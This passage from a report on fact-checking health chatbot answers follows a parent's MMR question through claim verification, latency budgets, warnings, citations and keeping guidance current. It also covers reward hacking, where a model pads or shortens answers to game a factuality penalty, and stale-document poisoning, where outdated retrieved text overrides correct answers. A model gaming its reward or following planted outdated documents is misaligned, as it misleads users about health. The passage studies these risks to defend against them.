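The developers attribute the rise from 14.6% to 27.3% to facts missing from the graph. That is plausible, but the same graph halved the share for Med-Qwen2-7B, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. The averages in the paper's text (29.2% for text only and 34.2% with DRKG) also don't match these results. A lower share is an improvement only if the labels that disappeared were wrong.

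Human judgments are a better test. The developers report that, on claims where the graph changed the verdict, annotators agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These figures could not add up to more than 100% if the two verdicts always conflicted, so at least one must cover a different set of claims. In the more informative breakdown by subject, overruling the text was correct in 72% of changed verdicts about drug side effects and 68% of those about treatments, but harmful in 23% of those about lifestyle. A builder could therefore consult the graph for C3 and leave claims about sleep or diet to the text. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) combine text and graph in a similar system, TripleCheck, which highlights supported statements for the user.

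### Rules for numbers, dates and negation

Some comparisons don't need a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) turned summaries of hospital stays into statements with four parts: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. For each statement, a program finds the most similar entry in the patient's record and applies fixed rules. The statement and the entry must match in their numbers and units, the order of events, and whether something happened. Three more rules check for omissions, impossible combinations and missing consequences, such as pneumonia without antibiotics.

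In a test on 3,786 statements, the program accepted 82% of the correct ones, and 89% of the statements it accepted were correct. It also accepted 288 of the 944 unsupported statements (about 30%), which is too many for a system that works alone. Removing the number check lowered F1 the most, from 0.86 to 0.70. The ablation results are somewhat suspect, because a statement has to pass every check, so removing one should let more correct statements through, but Zeba and colleagues report that fewer got through.

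Checking a claim against health guidance is harder than checking it against a patient record, which usually contains one correct value. A guideline gives a range, so the rule for C3 has to test whether the dose falls within the range for the child's weight. For dates, the rule should test whether the guidance was in force when the parent asked.

A simple rule also helps with C4. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a program that flags any gene or database identifier that appears in an answer but not in the evidence. A health checker could do the same with trial sizes, and would flag "40,000" because no retrieved passage contains it.

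### From several passages to one verdict

Suppose the checker finds three passages for C2. Cochrane's mumps estimate scores −2, a page about vaccine storage scores 0, and a study that found measles antibodies ten years after one dose scores +1. The average is −0.33, close to neutral, even though Cochrane, an excellent source, directly contradicts the claim. Irrelevant passages shouldn't count, and several copies of the same study should count only once.

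Accepting a claim as soon as any passage supports it is also risky. If the verifier wrongly labels 5% of passages as "supported", and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among ten passages is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It is safer to use the verdict based on the best-ranked relevant source, and to record a conflict when good sources disagree.

Averaging does more harm at the level of the whole answer. FAITH's answer score is the plain average of its claim scores. An answer about fever might contain nine true, harmless claims that score 0.8 each and one claim that recommends ten times the safe dose of ibuprofen, which scores −0.9. Its average would be 0.63, ranking it above an answer with ten true but less well-documented claims that score 0.5 each.

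A limit on the share of unsupported claims can still miss one dangerous error. The genomics assistant fails an answer if at least 30% of its statements are unsupported, so the overdose, as one claim in ten, would not trigger the limit on its own. In that system, a language model can also fail the answer on its overall judgment. MedRAGChecker reports drug errors separately, which at least keeps them visible.

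A health checker could instead multiply each claim's chance of being false by the harm it would do, and judge the answer by its worst claim. With invented numbers for the MMR answer:

| Claim | Chance it is false or unsafe as written | Harm if followed (0–10) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.1 |
| C2 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.8 |
| C3 | 0.30 | 8 | 2.4 |
| C4 | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 |

The answer scores 4.8, the risk of its worst claim, rather than the average of 2.2, because a parent who believes C2 may skip the second dose. C3 has the second-highest risk, even though it is probably fine for most children. Clinicians would have to set the harm scores. The threshold must also be chosen carefully, because one false alarm can fail a good answer when answers are judged by their worst claim.

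## Running the checks inside a live conversation

A research team can let a checker spend minutes on each answer, but a parent in a live chat is waiting for a reply. Running the checker before the answer appears makes her wait longer, but if it runs afterwards, she may already have read C2, the claim that one dose protects for life, and closed the app.

### Five places for the check

| Place | Added wait | Errors it prevents or catches | Errors it misses | Can the user read a false claim first? |
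|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers written in advance | Almost none | Invented claims, since the chatbot writes nothing new | Mismatched answers; questions nobody prepared for | Only if reviewers missed it |
| Sources fetched before generation | Often under a second | Gaps in the model's knowledge | Claims that misstate the sources or go beyond them | Yes |
| Checks during generation | Milliseconds per token, or a pause before the first sentence | Invented names, numbers and references | False combinations of real things, such as C2 | A few words, or none if the system holds back each sentence |
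| Checks on the finished draft | Seconds | Any claim that splitting, retrieval and the verifier handle correctly | Errors in those three steps | Not if the checker catches it |
| Correction after display | None | The same, with time for slower searches | The same, plus users who have left | Yes |

Checks during generation can be very fast. *Kelp* (2025) describes a detector with 20 million parameters that adds less than half a millisecond per token, or at most 0.15 seconds over a 300-token answer. *HalluGuard* (2026) reports less than a millisecond of extra processing per question. Kelp looks for harmful content, so only its speed is relevant to a health checker. The best evidence on detecting false details in medical answers comes from the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained. The stronger probe caught 71% of invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the team considers that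 performance too unreliable for a live product.

A system can also hold back each sentence until it passes a check. *SentGuard* (2026) runs this check while the model writes the next sentence, so the user normally waits only for the first piece of text. It too targets harmful content. Medical advice is harder to judge one sentence at a time, because the chatbot may write "You can give her ibuprofen" and put the warning about dehydration in the next. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that checks on unfinished text often block harmless content because they lack the full context, while checks on the whole answer add a substantial delay.

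The best time to run the main check on health advice is after the chatbot finishes its draft and before the user sees it, because the draft then includes all the conditions on the advice. Whether this is practical depends on how long the check delays the answer.

### A time budget for twelve claims

Suppose a longer version of the MMR answer contains twelve claims, and each takes 0.8 seconds to check. Half of that is the search, which took about 0.4 seconds in VerifAI, the system from Košprdić and colleagues. The other half is an assumed time for the verifier. Suppose also that a cache of earlier verdicts covers 80% of claims, and that a lightweight classifier first filters the twelve claims down to five for checking.

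| Arrangement | Claims that need a full check | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 12 | 9.6 s |
| Four at a time | 12 | 2.4 s |
| All at once | 12 | 0.8 s |
| Cache, then one after another | 2.4 on average | 1.9 s on average |
| Filter, then one after another | 5 | 4.0 s |
| Filter, then four at a time | 5 | 1.6 s |

Running all the checks at once saves the most time, but the answer has to wait for the slowest one. If each of twelve checks independently has a 5% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The checker therefore needs a time limit, and it should treat a claim as unchecked rather than supported if its check runs out of time.

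A cache reduces computation much more than waiting time. If each of an answer's twelve claims independently has an 80% chance of being in the cache, all twelve will be there only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). When the checks run in parallel, the other 93% of answers still take 0.8 seconds to check because at least one claim is new.

The 80% figure comes from *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model whose developers check claims during training. Their cache of past verdicts is searched first for an identical claim, then for one with a similar meaning. Its hit rate rose from below 40% to about 80%, which cut outside searches by about 85%. A live chatbot would probably reuse fewer verdicts, because the training system samples many answers to the same question, while parents ask different questions. The developers also found that the cache could treat claims with slightly different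 doses as equivalent. A live checker could then approve ten times the correct dose of ibuprofen after approving the correct dose. It should reuse a verdict only if the numbers, units, ages, negations and country match exactly.

The filter will fail to send some false claims to the verifier. In Farrow's test, the checker caught about 78% of the planted errors. Adding a filter that recognises 80% of false claims would reduce this to about 62%, if its misses are unrelated to those of the other steps. Sending every claim about a medicine to the verifier would recover some of the missed claims and might not add any time. If this rule adds three claims to the filter's five, the checker still needs two rounds of four, which take 1.6 seconds in total.

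Splitting answers into claims also takes time. Baichuan's developers found GPT-5 too slow to do this during training, so they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. Once trained, the small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30.5%, so more than a quarter of them did not reach the verifier.

Suppose splitting takes one second, rewriting a sentence takes 1.5 seconds, and checks run four at a time. A draft with no flags is ready after 3.4 seconds, and one that needs a correction takes 5.7 seconds, including 0.8 to check the new sentence. These delays add to the time the model takes to write the draft, which is six seconds for 300 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Most chatbots make this wait less noticeable by displaying words as the model produces them, which isn't possible if a checker holds back the draft.

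The checker can reduce the delay by starting on each sentence as soon as the model finishes it, so that most checks would finish while the model was still writing. It would treat these early verdicts as provisional and revise them if a later sentence added a condition.

### What to do with a flagged claim

The checker can withhold a flagged claim, have the chatbot rewrite it and check the new version, qualify it with missing conditions, display it with a warning, or refer the user to a clinician. The choice depends on the verdict and on the harm the claim could do.

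The chatbot should rewrite C2 rather than delete it, because deletion would leave the parent unaware that her daughter needs a second dose. The checker should give the chatbot the passage that contradicts C2, prompt it for a corrected sentence, and check that sentence too, since it may contain a new error. For example, the chatbot might add that the second dose is due at four to six years, which would be wrong in England. If a second attempt also fails the check, the checker can insert an approved sentence about the two-dose schedule.

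The chatbot should state C3's conditions: the minimum age, a dose that suits the child's weight, and the warning about dehydration. Copying these from the official label is safer than writing new text. If the parent has already mentioned that her daughter is drowsy or has had very few wet nappies, the chatbot should begin by telling her to get medical help promptly.

C4, the invented trial, should be removed. The parent loses nothing useful, and the phrase "confirmed all this" gave the other claims false authority. If she wants evidence, the chatbot can cite the Cochrane review instead.

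The parent would then read:

> Yes. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. One dose protects most children, but your daughter will need a second, and your clinic can tell you when it's due. If she has a fever afterwards, you can give her ibuprofen if she's old enough for the product and isn't dehydrated. The dose must suit her weight, and a pharmacist can help you work it out.

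None of these three claims needs a warning. Warnings are more useful when good sources disagree, or when the checker can't settle a claim that matters to the user. They should come from the verifier, not the first filter, which may wrongly flag C1. A false warning on C1 could lead a parent to postpone the vaccine.

Withholding too much also has a cost: the most accurate of the Japanese cancer chatbots declined nine questions that its source could answer.

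### What warnings do to beliefs

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether warnings like ChatGPT's standard disclaimer ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") protect readers. In the first of two experiments, 603 American adults read either a neutral article or a misleading one in favour of trickle-down economics, which the team had prepared from ChatGPT 3.5 output. They then rated statements on the subject. The misleading article shifted their answers, and adding ChatGPT's disclaimer after it made no significant difference. A 174-word explanation, placed before the article, of why AI text can be biased or invented also made no significant difference, although it lowered people's trust in AI in general.

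In the second experiment, with 620 people, some participants read a specific 77-word correction after the article, explaining that fact-checkers had found its evidence largely incorrect and summarising the criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence by a modest 0.36 standard deviations but did not eliminate it. Only people who had both the earlier warning about AI and the later correction gave answers that did not differ significantly from those of people who never read the misleading article.

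The team chose economics partly because few people have firm views on the theory and partly to avoid exposing participants to harmful health claims. Parents with strong opinions on vaccines may react differently, and so may people reading a chat rather than an article. Still, the results support checking C2 before the parent reads it. If a correction has to come later, it should name the false claim and explain what is wrong with it.

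There is less evidence on disclaimers in medical chats. For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025. Each participant judged 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's high fever. Five answers were inaccurate, and between 11% and 36% of participants rated each of these accurate. Some also rejected good advice, with 30% disagreeing that one of the accurate answers about fever was accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because the answers differed in other ways too, and no clinician verified which were accurate.

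Organisations that deploy a chatbot can also weaken its warning. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that displayed its warning about false answers only on the login page. It also cites research suggesting that warnings help users notice false answers. This is compatible with Spearing's result, since a reader may become more suspicious without knowing which sentence to doubt.

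### Highlighted text and citations

Highlighting can draw attention to a doubtful sentence, but *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that users may assume the unhighlighted text has passed a check. This is most dangerous when the highlights are based on the model's uncertainty, because they miss false claims the model is confident about. If C4 were highlighted and C2 were not, the parent might trust C2 more than she would have without any highlighting.

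*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link statements in an answer to facts in the question. With the highlights, people judged answers about 15 seconds faster and were better at recognising correct ones. When the model was wrong, however, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. The tasks were arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the size of the effect may differ for medical advice. Still, a health checker that marks supported sentences in green could cause the same problem whenever its verdict is wrong.

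*Highlight All the Phrases* reports two experiments with 208 people, who preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score and found it easier to check than plain text. These ratings don't show that people caught more errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

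In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people answering medical questions with a chatbot's help, 21 participants did not verify the chatbot's answers even though the interface showed how uncertain those answers were. Some said the answers seemed reliable and complete. Many participants who saw no uncertainty information did verify answers, perhaps partly because the interface displayed the verification tools prominently. Developers could do the same by putting a link to the evidence beside each important claim.

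Citations can help people reject false answers, but they also make answers more persuasive. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted an answer with one citation more than one with none, but that five citations earned no more trust than one. Random citations lowered trust. A citation that is on topic but doesn't support the claim is harder to spot.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, explanations in general increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A correction to C2 should therefore quote the relevant sentence from the vaccination schedule, which the parent can check, instead of giving a long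 explanation written by the model.

### A Ugandan chatbot with approved answers

*A Bi-lingual chatbot implementation for pandemic response using the transformer-based approach* (Atwine, Jjingo and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 chatbot for Uganda that works in English and Luganda. A classifier identifies the user's intent, such as asking about symptoms, and the program returns the approved text for that intent rather than writing its own answer. The team began with 505 intents and drew the answers from Uganda's health ministry, WHO, the CDC and literature that Ugandan physicians had reviewed. Local clinicians and village health workers then checked that the answers suited Uganda, for example that they referred to testing centres that exist there.

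A chatbot like this can't invent a trial, but it can misread a question and give the answer to a different one. The classifier correctly identified the intent of 96.8% of 13,222 test messages, but its F1 averaged equally across intents was only about 0.62 to 0.65, because it did far better on common intents than on rare ones. The detailed results group all the frequently asked questions under one label, so the near-perfect score for that label doesn't show how often the chatbot chose the right answer from among hundreds. The test may also have been too easy, because different wordings of the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

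If the classifier's confidence falls below 0.2, the chatbot uses a fallback reply. It also has a label for questions outside its scope, but recognised only 61% of such messages in Luganda. The 135 conversations in the first trial included about 30 intents that the team had not prepared for. People asked which testing centre was open at weekends and whether they were going to die. A parent with an unusual question about MMR could get the answer to a more common one, and a claim checker would pass it because every sentence is true. The program should therefore also test whether the approved answer addresses the question.

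### VerifAI and commercial groundedness checks

VerifAI checks the finished draft against the abstracts it cites, then colours each sentence green if supported, dark yellow or orange if partly supported, red if contradicted and grey if uncited. When the user points at a sentence, the interface displays the verdict, the abstract and the closest sentence in it, so an expert can overrule a bad verdict.

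The developers run the comparisons in parallel but acknowledge that the comparisons still delay the response. An early version of the search compared full-precision vectors and took 30 seconds per question. Compressing the vectors cut the combined search to about 0.4 seconds. PubMed's own search took 0.7 to 1.1 seconds and found fewer relevant papers.

VerifAI's main weakness is detecting contradictions. In a test of 122 claim–abstract pairs, its verifier missed six of 27 contradictions and labelled four of those six as supported, which the interface would colour green. In one of the other two, the claim was that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide affect the heart and circulation. The abstract reported that they affect the gut, but the verifier found "no evidence".

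VerifAI also leaves contradicted claims on the screen, marked in red. A researcher may want to inspect them, but a parent would be better off with a corrected answer. The design suits professional users, and Bayer has deployed a customised version to search its internal regulatory documents.

Košprdić and colleagues also compared VerifAI with commercial search tools in January 2026. They list Perplexity, You.com, Elicit and Consensus as tools that cite sources without verifying individual claims. They mark Scite as having verification in their table but say in the text that it has none. They developed VerifAI, which competes with these tools, and the products change often, so a buyer should check the current versions.

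Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell groundedness checks as cloud services. The customer submits an answer with its source documents, and the service scores how well the documents support the answer. This can catch a chatbot that misstates a drug label, but not an error in the label itself.

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health and Anthropic announced healthcare features for Claude. To compare such products with VerifAI, a hospital would need to know which claims each one checks, which sources it uses, whether the check runs before the user sees the answer, and how often it misses errors. On-screen citations give only partial information about the sources and none about the rest.

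### Moving the check into training

Baichuan's developers published a much fuller account of their checks. They use claim checking mainly to train the model to write fewer false claims. They train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to write answers that score higher. One program scores how well an answer meets medical criteria. In parallel, a fact verifier splits the answer into claims, searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

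A simple penalty for the share of false claims can backfire. The model can lower that share by adding many true but useless statements, or by writing very short answers. The developers address padding by grouping claims that mean the same thing and giving more weight to those central to the answer. They address excessive caution by making the penalty depend on the answer's medical quality:

total reward = task score + λ × factuality score.

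The factuality score is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, multiplied by −1, so it ranges from −1 to 0. The multiplier λ is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75, 0.5 at a task score of 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. If an answer has a task score of 0.85 and a fifth of its claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain, its reward is 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.75. The model therefore learns to give useful answers before it faces the full penalty for such claims.

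The developers measured the result with HealthBench-Hallu, a test they created to check the claims in a model's answers to the HealthBench conversations. It uses GPT-5 to split the answers into claims and checks them with live searches instead of the cache. The hallucination rate is the number of refuted claims plus half the number of uncertain ones, divided by the total number of claims.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Hallucination rate |
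|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without fact training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

Fact training nearly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. A fixed penalty reduced refuted claims about as much but lowered the score far more. Baichuan-M3 had a small lead over GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, only because it had fewer uncertain claims. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims.

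The benchmark uses a stronger version of the verifier that supplied the training reward. If both versions miss the same kinds of errors, the model could learn to make those errors while its score still improved. At the remaining refuted rate of 2.45%, an answer with 40 claims would still contain about one refuted claim on average.

The developers then compared the model's false claims with its apparent internal knowledge. After fact training, 44.9% of refuted claims matched that knowledge, a higher share than before. The developers conclude that training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its internal knowledge and didn't add to it. They call the remaining errors predominantly "honest", although 44.9% is less than half. Repeated sampling may miss errors that match the model's internal knowledge, so a chatbot trained this way still needs outside evidence when it answers a parent.

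### Follow-up questions and earlier mistakes

After reading the corrected answer, the parent might ask, "And the second one?" The checker needs the earlier messages to identify this as a question about the second dose of MMR. Very short replies can be difficult even for a system designed for conversation. Atwine and colleagues' classifier recognised none of the ten Luganda test messages that meant "yes".

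Their chatbot uses up to eight previous turns to choose its next action. With a limit like that, a kidney problem mentioned early in a long conversation could be lost before the parent asks about ibuprofen. A checker should keep the child's age, weight, illnesses, medicines and country in a separate record that the parent can correct.

New information can also make an old answer unsafe. Suppose the checker approved C3 with its conditions, and five messages later the parent mentions that her daughter has hardly drunk anything all day. The chatbot should return to the ibuprofen advice even if the parent has asked about something else. To make this possible, the checker can store each claim with its conditions and recheck only the claims that the new fact affects, in this case one instead of twelve.

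If the checker discovers an error after the answer has appeared, the next message should begin with the correction, because silently editing the old message won't help a parent who has already read it. The chatbot could write, "I told you that one dose gives lifelong protection. That was wrong, and your daughter needs a second dose." The system should also mark the old claim as false in the history that the chatbot receives. Otherwise the chatbot may rely on that claim again when the parent asks whether to book another appointment. If she has left the chat, the system needs to send urgent corrections as notifications, which works only if she has agreed to receive them.

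### Voice

A voice assistant can't show colours or links, and a listener can't easily go back to a sentence they missed, so checking answers before delivering them matters even more in speech than in text. The first sentence is the hardest to check in time, because several seconds of silence can make the user think the system has failed. The assistant can fill the gap with a short remark that makes no medical claim, such as "I'm checking that".

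Once a spoken answer has begun, the checker has more time than it would with text. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, which is enough time to check several claims in the next sentence. The assistant should still finish checking any advice about a medicine, including the conditions attached to it, before starting to speak that advice.

Speech recognition adds another source of error. If the system transcribes "fifteen kilograms" as "fifty", the checker may approve a dose for the wrong weight. The assistant should repeat the weight and wait for the parent to confirm it, then send the dose to her phone as text. Atwine and colleagues list speech as future work for their chatbot and expect it to be difficult in two languages.

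### Privacy when claims leave the system

Claim splitting adds the context each claim needs to be understood on its own, which can also reveal more about the user. "She can have ibuprofen" discloses little, but "a one-year-old with kidney disease and a fever can have ibuprofen" includes a child's age, diagnosis and symptoms. If the checker sends twelve such claims to a search engine and an outside verifier, two more companies receive details that the parent gave only to the chatbot.

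The checker can find the label by sending only the product name and the country, then compare the child's details with the label on its own servers. It should remove names, dates of birth and addresses from every query. Removing the age or illness is riskier, because the search may then miss the exception that applies to this child. When those details are necessary, the comparison should run locally if possible.

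VerifAI searches its own index of 25.5 million PubMed abstracts, and its answer-writing model and verifier are small enough for an organisation to run in-house. Its developers mention privacy as one reason to choose smaller, local models. But VerifAI can also connect to outside models such as OpenAI's, so how well it protects privacy depends on how an organisation sets it up.

The checker can safely cache its verdict on a general claim, such as "one dose of MMR gives lifelong protection", and reuse it for every parent. But a claim that combines a rare disease, an age and a town could identify a child, so the checker should keep it out of the shared cache and delete it once it is no longer needed for the conversation.

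## Keeping the checker current as guidance and false claims change

A cached verdict may be out of date even if it was correct when the checker stored it. Since then, someone may have revised the guidance behind it, reworded an old false claim, or invented a new one. These changes affect different parts of the checker, so retraining the classifier fixes only some of the resulting errors.

| Change | Example | What fails |
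|---|---|---|
| A new false claim appears | A fake WHO warning about Indian milk | Retrieval, because no document rebuts the claim yet; the classifier, because it has no labelled example |
| An old false claim returns in new words | Radio waves caused the 1918 flu | The classifier and any list of known myths, because both depend on wording |
| An authority revises its guidance | England moves the second MMR dose | Stored passages, cached verdicts and training labels |

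*No, radio waves didn't cause the Spanish flu of 1918* (2026), published on 30 November by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, rebuts a claim similar to the theory that 5G caused COVID-19. A checker whose list of myths mentions only 5G could miss the radio-wave claim, even though its collection already includes documents that attribute the 1918 pandemic to an influenza virus.

Revised guidance is harder to notice because the verifier still works properly but checks answers against outdated text. On 1 January 2026, England moved the second MMR dose from three years and four months to 18 months for children born on or after 1 July 2024. A leaflet from 2025 now gives the wrong age for the second dose for the one-year-old in the example conversation, though it is still correct for a child born in June 2024.

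### Classifiers on later events

Cheatham, Kummervold and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the vaccine stance of Italian tweets and addressing language changes*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on tweets from November 2019 to June 2020. It correctly classified 72.8% of test tweets from those months, but only 62.1% of tweets from April to September 2021, after the COVID-19 vaccines had arrived. Adding later tweets to the training data raised accuracy on the 2021 tweets to 71.3% without lowering it on the older ones. However, the later test set contained only about 87 tweets, so the improvement came from eight tweets. The labels recorded whether a tweet promoted or discouraged vaccination, not whether it was true.

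A longer test supports the same conclusion. For *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (2022), Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues collected COVID-19 tweets over 25 months from January 2020. They trained classifiers on the first three months and tested them on each later month. The performance of most of the BERT models fell towards chance. Classifiers that also used signals such as likes and shares declined more slowly, but ended at about the same level. Adding 11 public fake-news datasets to the training data made the results slightly worse. Other classifiers supplied the test labels, so part of the decline may be due to the labels getting worse over time.

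Many published scores hide this problem because researchers mix old and new posts before splitting them into training and test sets. *It's about Time* (2023) reran four rumour-detection benchmarks with every test post later than the training posts, and performance dropped substantially. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023) found a significant drop in classifying opinions on vaccines, as did *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021) in classifying COVID-19 misinformation that was not in the training data. Newer work hasn't solved this problem. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (2026) acknowledges that its two COVID-19 datasets can't establish how a detector would perform in a later outbreak.

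In *Classifying COVID-19 vaccine narratives* (2022), the examples for one category date from 2020, and most concern Russia's registration of the first COVID-19 vaccine. A classifier trained on them could learn to associate the category with Russia.

Larger language models also rely on names to judge claims. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. For a claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, the probability it assigned to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The drop suggests that the model had been recalling how events turned out, which doesn't help with new rumours. It isn't a sign of poor reasoning, because nobody could verify the masked version.

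### From rumour to database entry

In the summer of 2026 a message spread on Indian social media with a doctored article attached. It claimed that WHO had warned about adulterated dairy products, and that India produced only 140 million litres of milk while consuming 640 million. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, said the warning was fake. The Hindi-language newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reported the denial at 1:20 a.m. on 4 August, and Organiser's *Fact Check* (2026) followed in English on 5 August.

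| Stage | Date | Delay since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Message begins to spread | Unknown | – |
| Official denial | By 1:20 a.m. on 4 August | Unknown |
| English report of the denial | 5 August | About a day |
| Entry in a checker's database | 6 August at the latest, if the checker collects English reports daily and a person approves them the same day | Up to a day |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows which delays a builder can control. Collecting Hindi reports as well would save about a day. The first delay matters most and is hardest to measure. Deshbandhu describes the message as spreading rapidly "these days", which means it started before the denial but doesn't tell us when. A chatbot's own logs could help, since they would record when users first asked about the warning.

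Before the denial, a search of WHO's site would have found no such warning, and the correct verdict on the warning would have been "unaddressed". If the checker had split the message into separate claims, it could still have contradicted the production figure at that point. India's official statistics for 2023–24 put milk production at about 239 million tonnes, or roughly 640 million litres a day, which matches the amount the message said was consumed.

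Sometimes a database entry already includes the official response when it is published. Full Fact's *Viral video does not show new strain of Covid found in Northampton* (2026), published on 9 November, includes a statement from the UK Health Security Agency that nobody had notified it of a new strain anywhere in the country. Authorities can be far slower to answer requests to correct their own pages. The CDC took about 17 months to answer two such requests.

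### Stale-document poisoning

Withdrawn guidance can mislead even a model that knows the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in which an official source replaced an earlier rule: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, authorities once routinely recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, then withdrew or narrowed that advice.

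The team asked each question without any document, kept those the model answered correctly, and asked them again with one outdated document added. GPT-5.5, tested on 27 June 2026, abandoned its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions (89%), but on only 12 of 46 legal questions (26%).

The 89% is probably close to a worst case, because the main version of the test labelled the old document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. In a comparison on medical questions with smaller models from 2024, the instruction to follow the document produced failure rates of 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. With neutral wording, the rates were 37% and 30%, still far too high for a health chatbot. When given current documents, six open models corrected 97–100% of the medical answers they had originally got wrong.

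A verifier is especially vulnerable to outdated guidance because it is meant to judge a claim by the passage it is given and ignore what it learned in training. The better it does this, the more consistently it will approve claims that match an outdated vaccination schedule. The checker therefore has to deal with outdated passages before they reach the verifier.

### Publication dates and validity periods

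A model can't determine from a publication date when a recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether stating that date helps, using 50 of the reversals. They kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, once before the guidance changed and once after. Two further versions stated when the old evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The score below is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference.

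| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The larger models applied an explicit end date almost perfectly but rarely worked one out from the dates alone. The models had only two answers to choose from, so free conversation may be harder. The result still strongly supports storing a validity period (the dates between which the guidance applies) with every passage.

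For England's schedule, the record must include the group the advice covers as well as its dates. The advice to give the second dose at three years and four months no longer applies to children born on or after 1 July 2024, but a child born the day before won't reach that age until late October 2027. If the checker had deleted the old passage on 1 January 2026, it would have started wrongly correcting accurate advice for older children.

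Ranking newer documents higher is simpler but much less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues scored documents with

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency,

plus 0.1 for text that explicitly replaces older guidance. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, this reduced failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. GPT-4o still failed on 53% of the medical questions, down from 62%. When the dates were wrong, the formula never chose the current document.

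Ranking sources partly by date can also go wrong when every date is right. Suppose a collection runs from 2019 to 2026 and the claim is C1, that large studies found no link between MMR and autism. Cochrane's 2021 review, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.59. The CDC's page as rewritten in 2025, with a similarity of 0.8, ranks higher because it scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83.

*Chronofy* (2026) also found that simply favouring recent documents does harm. The best discount rate for older documents ranged from zero for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events, so a checker would need different settings for schedules and for basic biology. The method adds less than five milliseconds per query. However, its tests relied on correct dates supplied with the data, and its own date parser covered only 37.8% of cases.

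### Models that notice a revision but apply only part of it

Giving the chatbot the current guideline doesn't guarantee a current answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the change. These are the results for five of the models.

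| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

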